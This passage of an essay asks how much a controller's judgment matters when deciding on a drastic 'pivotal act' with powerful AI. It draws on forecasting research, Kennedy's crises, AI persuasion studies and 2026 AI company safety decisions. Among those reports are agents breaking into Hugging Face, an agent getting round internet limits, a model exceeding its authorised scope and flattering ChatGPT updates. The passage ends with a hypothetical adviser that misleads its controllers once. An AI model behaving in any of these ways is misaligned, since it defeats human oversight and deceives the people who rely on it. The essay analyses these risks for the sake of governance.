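A review would hold controllers to account for their reasoning. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, under which people answer only for results. The Good Judgment Project compared the two in a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015, with 1,850 volunteers and 137 questions about world events. The researchers trained all the volunteers in the same methods, then randomly assigned each person to be scored on accuracy, on reasoning, or on both equally. Half of the reasoning score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the person's written explanations.

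The group scored on reasoning did worst. Its combined forecasts scored 0.33 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, compared with 0.28 for the group scored on accuracy and 0.30 for the group scored on both. The gap grew over the season, although the differences between individuals were small. The people scored on reasoning forecast worse than those scored on accuracy even though they had followed the recommended methods more diligently.

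They did write more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from this group, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. These changes improved the forecasts 85% of the time, whichever group the writer was in. So written reasons seem to help colleagues more than they help the writer.

Results from other experiments are more mixed. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. Outcome accountability worked better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability on simple ones, by about one. But results varied enormously even among tasks of similar complexity, and the reviewers who rated the tasks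 classed thinking up new product ideas as simple. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* also reports that process accountability helped with simple judgments but not complex ones.

A pivotal act is about as complex as a task can be, so these findings seem to favour outcome accountability. But outcome accountability works by letting people learn from results, which the tournament supplied several times a month. A controller who gets only one try can't learn this way. That leaves process accountability or none for the decision itself, and the evidence on process accountability is discouraging. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) state their finding in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised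 by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally didn't help with highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made people worse at them.

Process accountability may improve integrity more than judgment. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau in which people made simulated investments on someone else's behalf. Those who expected to explain how they had decided made fewer risky choices that would profit themselves at the client's expense, while those who expected to answer for the outcome made more. Institutional reviews could therefore, like security vetting, be better at catching selfishness than bad judgment.

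Accountability sometimes leads people to conform to the views of whoever they answer to, as Beck (2017) notes in introducing an interview with Tetlock. Leaders who know that the board wants to beat a competitor may write persuasive arguments for going faster. A company could reduce this risk by using reviewers whose opinions the leaders don't know. It could also score the leaders' smaller decisions on both results and reasoning. In the tournament, individuals scored on both were about as accurate as those scored on accuracy alone, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of the reasoning group.

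### Kennedy and Cuba

The most famous evidence that procedure changes decisions comes from two crises under President Kennedy. In April 1961 he approved the landing at the Bay of Pigs after misreading his military chiefs' estimate that it had a "fair chance" of success. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis starts from Kennedy's question afterwards, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis replied that stupidity was certainly not the answer, because the advisers were among the most talented in the history of American government. His explanation, as Qureshi (2026) summarizes it in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, was that people in such groups unwittingly conform to the general consensus.

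In October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. This time he consulted a special committee, the ExComm, which included many of the same advisers. He brought in outside experts, had subgroups prepare competing plans, and stayed away from some meetings so people would speak freely. He chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis later described this process as a model for avoiding groupthink.

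Historians have found a good deal wrong with Janis's account. Records released after he wrote it fit parts of what he said about the Bay of Pigs poorly, and *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests that a "runaway norm" escalated within the group instead. If his account were right, it would be very encouraging for institutional reviews, because it would mean that much the same people made a far better decision under better procedures.

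Accounts of the missile crisis have changed more, because President Kennedy secretly recorded the ExComm's meetings. Scholars have had access to the recordings since 1997 (Schwarz 2013, *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*). Stern (2012) concludes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American memory* that the members' memoirs, including Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, can't be taken seriously as accurate accounts of the meetings. History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* calls Robert Kennedy "a hawk from the start" and quotes him suggesting that the United States stage an incident to justify an invasion.

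The ExComm's discussions were often poor. Bernstein finds in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* that the ExComm hardly considered several likely Soviet motives, such as defending Cuba or answering the American missiles in Turkey. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy that secret diplomacy was safer and that the United States could still take other steps if it failed. The ExComm gave little attention to this argument for starting with a reversible step. Nobody on it dwelled on the chance that someone further down the chain of command would make a catastrophic mistake, though several people nearly made one. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, for example, and a Soviet submarine captain apparently came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

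Kennedy ended the confrontation with a private bargain. His brother told the Soviets that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if they kept the deal secret, and Bernstein says that only about half of the top advisers knew. The journalist Fred Kaplan claims in WNYC Studios' *Missile Crisis Memories* that everyone else in the room wanted to bomb the missiles and only Kennedy wanted the trade. If that is even roughly right, a majority vote would have chosen war, as in the 40% column of the earlier table, and Kennedy's judgment prevented it.

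The procedure may still have helped. Kennedy leaned towards an air strike on the first day, and nearly a week of secret discussion passed before he announced the blockade, which left room for a bargain. The committee may have helped most by delaying the decision. But good luck with a submarine isn't evidence of good procedure, and comparing the two decisions can't show how much of the improvement came from procedure, because they were about different problems and the second group had learned from the first failure.

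### What AI companies decided in 2026

Several recent decisions by AI companies would be good material for a review. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI announced a much wider pause in September, after another agent got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

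These decisions are mildly good evidence about OpenAI's leaders, who gave up something valuable when they got bad news. But unlike the pauses, a pivotal act would be irreversible and would not follow failures that were hard to ignore. The pauses were safety measures, but they don't show how well the company weighed its options. A reviewer would need to know what else the leaders considered, who disagreed, and what evidence they had agreed would justify restarting.

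Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this, since stopping alone could leave a careless rival in front. But the old rule limited how much depended on the leaders' judgment. Now they have to estimate how far behind their rivals are, the same difficult estimate the dozen people in the earlier example have to make, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. The policy provides for published risk reports, but these cover dangers and safeguards more than the quality of that estimate.

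Both companies promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the pledge. The evaluators get short pilot projects, can't read staff Slack messages, and can talk only to certain people. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat.

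ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord of 29 September. The accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one page long. Companies that signed it agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. OpenAI already had a board safety committee that could delay releases, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

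| Arrangement | What it covers | Does it examine strategic decisions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | No |
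| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Slightly, if a planned follow-up in 2027 goes ahead |
| External auditor under the accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | No |
| Board committee under the accord | Reports on those controls, and whether the company fixes problems | Not required |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Whether a model is safe enough to release | Only decisions about releases |

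Transluce's follow-up comes closest to reviewing the institution, because OpenAI intends to give it information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Apollo's terms show how hard it would be to go further. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That may be a fair rule for technical facts, but evidence that leaders ignored a warning often consists of employees' accounts.

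The auditors need oversight too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord's independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors, although her own firm sells such assessments. A federal task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Because lawyers can demand internal messages and question executives under oath, the lawsuit could reveal more than any of the audits about how the company makes strategic decisions, but only after it has made them.

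A board committee could do the same job earlier. It might review the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra by asking when staff first raised the problem, what probability they gave to a serious incident, and whether anyone wanted to release the model anyway. Nothing in the accord prevents this, and the decision reflects rather well on the company.

### Theatre, delay and emergencies

A company could satisfy every item on the checklist without making better decisions. A chief executive can appoint an official sceptic and carry on as before. The forecasters who followed the recommended methods most diligently without becoming more accurate may have been sincere, which suggests that a company could also follow its procedures sincerely without deciding any better. Reviewers should look for decisions that the procedure changed. If no objection had altered any of a company's last thirty major decisions,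 either its leaders are nearly always right the first time or they are ignoring objections.

Good procedure also takes time. If a rival is two weeks from a dangerous breakthrough, a three-week review amounts to a decision to wait. Companies can agree in advance on a shorter procedure and on temporary measures to take while it runs, though a shorter procedure will usually draw on fewer independent sources.

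Capture is harder to prevent, because the company normally chooses the reviewers, pays them and controls what they see. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before engaging it as an evaluator, and Goodfire turned the offer down. An outside body could assign reviewers instead, but whoever controlled that body might have their own views about who should win. Strauss chose the board that judged Oppenheimer, and the board's formal independence did little to protect Oppenheimer.

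In an emergency, formal powers may count for little. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but lost the dispute within a week. Kennedy had an elaborate committee but settled the Cuban missile crisis on terms he hid from half of his top advisers. A leader with a very powerful AI might not need the staff's cooperation, so a formal veto would be worthless if the system obeyed whoever typed the order.

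Engineers could enforce the veto in the system itself, for example by making the AI refuse any drastic order unless two of three keyholders had approved it. Reviewers could test that by having one keyholder try to give such an order alone. But two of the keyholders might be unreachable or dead when an order was urgently needed, so the designers would be tempted to include an emergency override. Reviewers would then have to find out who held the override and whether that person had good judgment.

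## Whether AI advice makes the controller's judgment matter less

Whoever held an emergency override would also have a very powerful AI to consult. The dozen people deciding whether to disable their rivals' data centres could ask it how close the rivals are, which options the team has missed, and how each government would react. If it answers these questions better than any human, the team may only need to be honest enough to ask them and sensible enough to take the answers seriously. Boards and governments could then go back to vetting candidates only for integrity, which they already know roughly how to do.

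Simple arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose an adviser answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a controller answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the adviser is right in about four-fifths of those cases. A controller who always defers is right 90% of the time, even with no judgment of their own, while the 70% controller who insists on their own view in half of the disagreements is right only 80% of the time.

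The arithmetic assumes that the adviser really is that much better, and that the controller knows it.

### How good AI judgment was in 2026

In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested language models on a business question whose answer nobody yet knew. They took 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training ended. An AI condensed each project's page into about 500 words, leaving out its name and the money raised so far. Each model then compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more.

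The researchers divided the same 870 comparisons among 346 managers. Three investors with business-school training also ranked all 30 projects, working on paper and on camera so that they couldn't get help from an AI. The researchers registered everyone's predictions before the results were known.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
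| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

With only 30 projects, the large gap between the best model and the best investor narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). The investors were current MBA students or recent graduates, so the result is weak evidence about people who have picked companies for decades. The ranking also depends on the measure. The managers' five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's five favourites raised 50% as much.

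Nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would do best. The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models tested, although they did well on most standard benchmarks. When Csaszar and colleagues tested the models on another 26 projects, the new ranking correlated with the old one at about 0.54. A controller would have to choose an adviser before seeing the results, and might well choose a mediocre one.

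AI has also caught up in forecasting competitions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events, and the Cup's questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict data-centre construction. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months.

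Metaculus also runs a stricter contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The table shows the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
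| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals had done better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion in July from the institute's own continuing test. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in the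 autumn.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current market price. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) adjusted for the number of forecasters and calculated that none, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten that price. Part of their apparent skill on these questions may therefore come from staying close to the market price, and a team considering a pivotal act would have no such price to follow.

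The best AI systems are now roughly as good as professional forecasters at short-range questions about public events. That is still some way short of the superhuman adviser the objection assumes. If the controller and the adviser are equally accurate, a disagreement gives the controller no reason to defer.

### The questions that competitions leave out

A controller would mostly ask other kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists four on which AI still has to prove itself:

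- Conditional questions, such as how a government would react if the team attacked. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.
- Causal questions, which ask what difference the attack itself would make. Researchers are testing these in Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.
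- Questions about AI progress, which humans and AI forecasters alike have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among the failures.
- Long-range questions, because nobody wants to wait decades to score the answers.

The question "What would the world look like in fifteen years if we disabled our rivals' AI next week?" belongs under all four headings. An AI capable of a pivotal act would presumably answer it better than the systems of 2026 could. But its controllers would need to know how much better, and they would have few earlier answers to such questions that had been checked for accuracy.

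### Grounds for trusting strategic advice

Advocates of building "AI intellectuals", meaning software that can do sophisticated strategic analysis, think this is easier than people assume. They argue that the most trusted human commentators work mainly from public information and careful analysis, which AI could plausibly imitate. They also say the human standard is low, because chief executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and mostly didn't get their jobs by being good at it. In their view, AI advisers could start out mediocre and still be useful, and people could learn gradually how far to trust them.

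The natural reply is that users may never have enough grounds to rely on an AI's answer to a question like "Which companies should fire their chief executives?", because nobody can easily test it. The advocates accept that testing is difficult but suggest partial checks. Developers could score an AI's forecasts, have it play strategy games, look for contradictions across thousands of its answers, and see whether it can predict what experts will conclude after long deliberation. The advocates add that people should be just as suspicious of human strategists, most of whom would refuse such tests.

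AI will probably end up with a better-documented record than any chief executive. That is a good reason to prefer an AI adviser to an untested human one, but it doesn't justify obeying the AI on an irreversible decision of a kind on which it has never been checked.

The advocates also concede that when leaders get a major decision wrong, the cause is often a conflict of interest or ideological stubbornness more than a lack of intelligence, and that somebody was often already recommending the right course. This counts against the objection, because leaders could neglect a brilliant AI's advice much as Kennedy's committee neglected Bohlen's during the missile crisis. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, similarly suggests in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the real challenge may be working out how to use accurate forecasts.

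### What the controller still has to do

Someone has to decide what to ask the AI. If the team asks how to disable the data centres with the fewest casualties, it may produce an excellent plan without anyone discussing whether to attack. A good adviser would raise that question unprompted, unless the team had told it to stick to the task.

The controller also has to understand what the answer depends on. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) imagines an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. None of them makes an obvious mistake, but the assumptions and doubts are lost along the way. Hill's account is theoretical, not experimental, but something like it happened when "roughly 30%" reached Kennedy as "a fair chance".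 Talking to the AI directly would shorten the chain, but a very capable system might have to compress a million pages of analysis into a single page that a human can read, and the controller would still depend on its choice of what to leave out.

If several AIs disagree, the controller must choose between them. Counting votes is a poor method, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. In the Kickstarter study, most of the GPT-5 variants produced rankings that correlated with each other at 0.80 or more, so agreement among them was worth little more than one opinion. The developers' reputations wouldn't have helped much either, as the Claude results show. A controller would need to see each adviser's record on similar questions, and would need enough judgment to ask for it.

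The AI may also tell the controller what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models because it flattered users too much. A careful controller could check for this by opening one conversation with "we have decided to attack" and another with "we have decided to wait". If the AI endorses both plans, its endorsement is not evidence for either. The check takes a few minutes, but only someone prepared to lose the AI's support would run it.

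Finally, somebody has to choose the goals. The AI can estimate the risk of war, but the controllers have to decide how much of that risk is worth accepting to stop a careless project. They could ask the AI about that too, and it might well give a thoughtful answer. But Dai's worry about moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive is most serious here, because no later event would reveal the error.

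### Persuasion without accuracy

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere measured how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 participants (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

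The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

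The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable claims per conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05) to the share of claims that were false.

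The participants were strangers discussing policy in a paid survey, whereas a controller would care much more about the answer and could have staff check the facts. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which an honest adviser wouldn't try to do. But they told it to persuade by providing information, so its messages would have looked much like a helpful briefing. Knowing the subject gave participants limited protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

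The experiments suggest two precautions. A controller could make the adviser write briefly and slowly, which would remove much of its persuasive advantage but also some useful information. A controller could also wait before deciding, since the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. But someone with two weeks to decide about a pivotal act would have to do so while the effect was still strong.

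### When people follow AI advice

A controller can fail by believing bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and people do both. In experiments Hill describes, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, while Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Logg's team also found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave such advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experienced officials may therefore be especially likely to overrule a good AI.

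Adding a human to an AI often fails to help. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. In the Kickstarter study, averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's reduced the correlation with the results from 0.74 to 0.67. Because the rankings were simply averaged, this doesn't show what would have happened if the investor had read and challenged Gemini's reasons.

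A controller can improve on a more accurate adviser only by being selective about which advice to reject. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time and the controller 70%. If, when they disagree, the controller rejects 60% of the bad advice and 10% of the good, the controller will be right 91.5% of the time, slightly better than by always deferring. If the controller instead rejects 20% of the good advice, that falls to 88.8%, which is worse than always deferring. Good advice is so much more common than bad that wrongly rejecting even a modest share of it can outweigh the benefit of catching errors.

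AI advice therefore narrows the judgment a controller needs but doesn't remove the need for it. Much of what remains is knowing when to trust the adviser, which is easier to test than judgment about a pivotal act as a whole. Testers could give candidates a few hundred questions with known answers, and have them answer each one, read an AI's advice, and answer again. They could then measure how often each candidate accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. They could also choose subjects that the candidates know nothing about but that experts understand well, since a controller consulting a superhuman AI would be a layman listening to an expert.

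Testers would have to be careful about how much bad advice they included. If the adviser in the test were right only 60% of the time, a candidate who ignored all advice and was right 70% of the time would outscore one who always deferred. With a real adviser who was right 90% of the time, the candidate who ignored advice would do 20 percentage points worse than the one who deferred. Testers should tell candidates the adviser's record beforehand and vary it to see who adjusts.

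The test would miss an adviser with aims of its own. Such an AI could give excellent advice for years, then mislead its controllers once, on the most important decision. A candidate who had learned from hundreds of test questions that the adviser was nearly always right would be less likely to question that advice.
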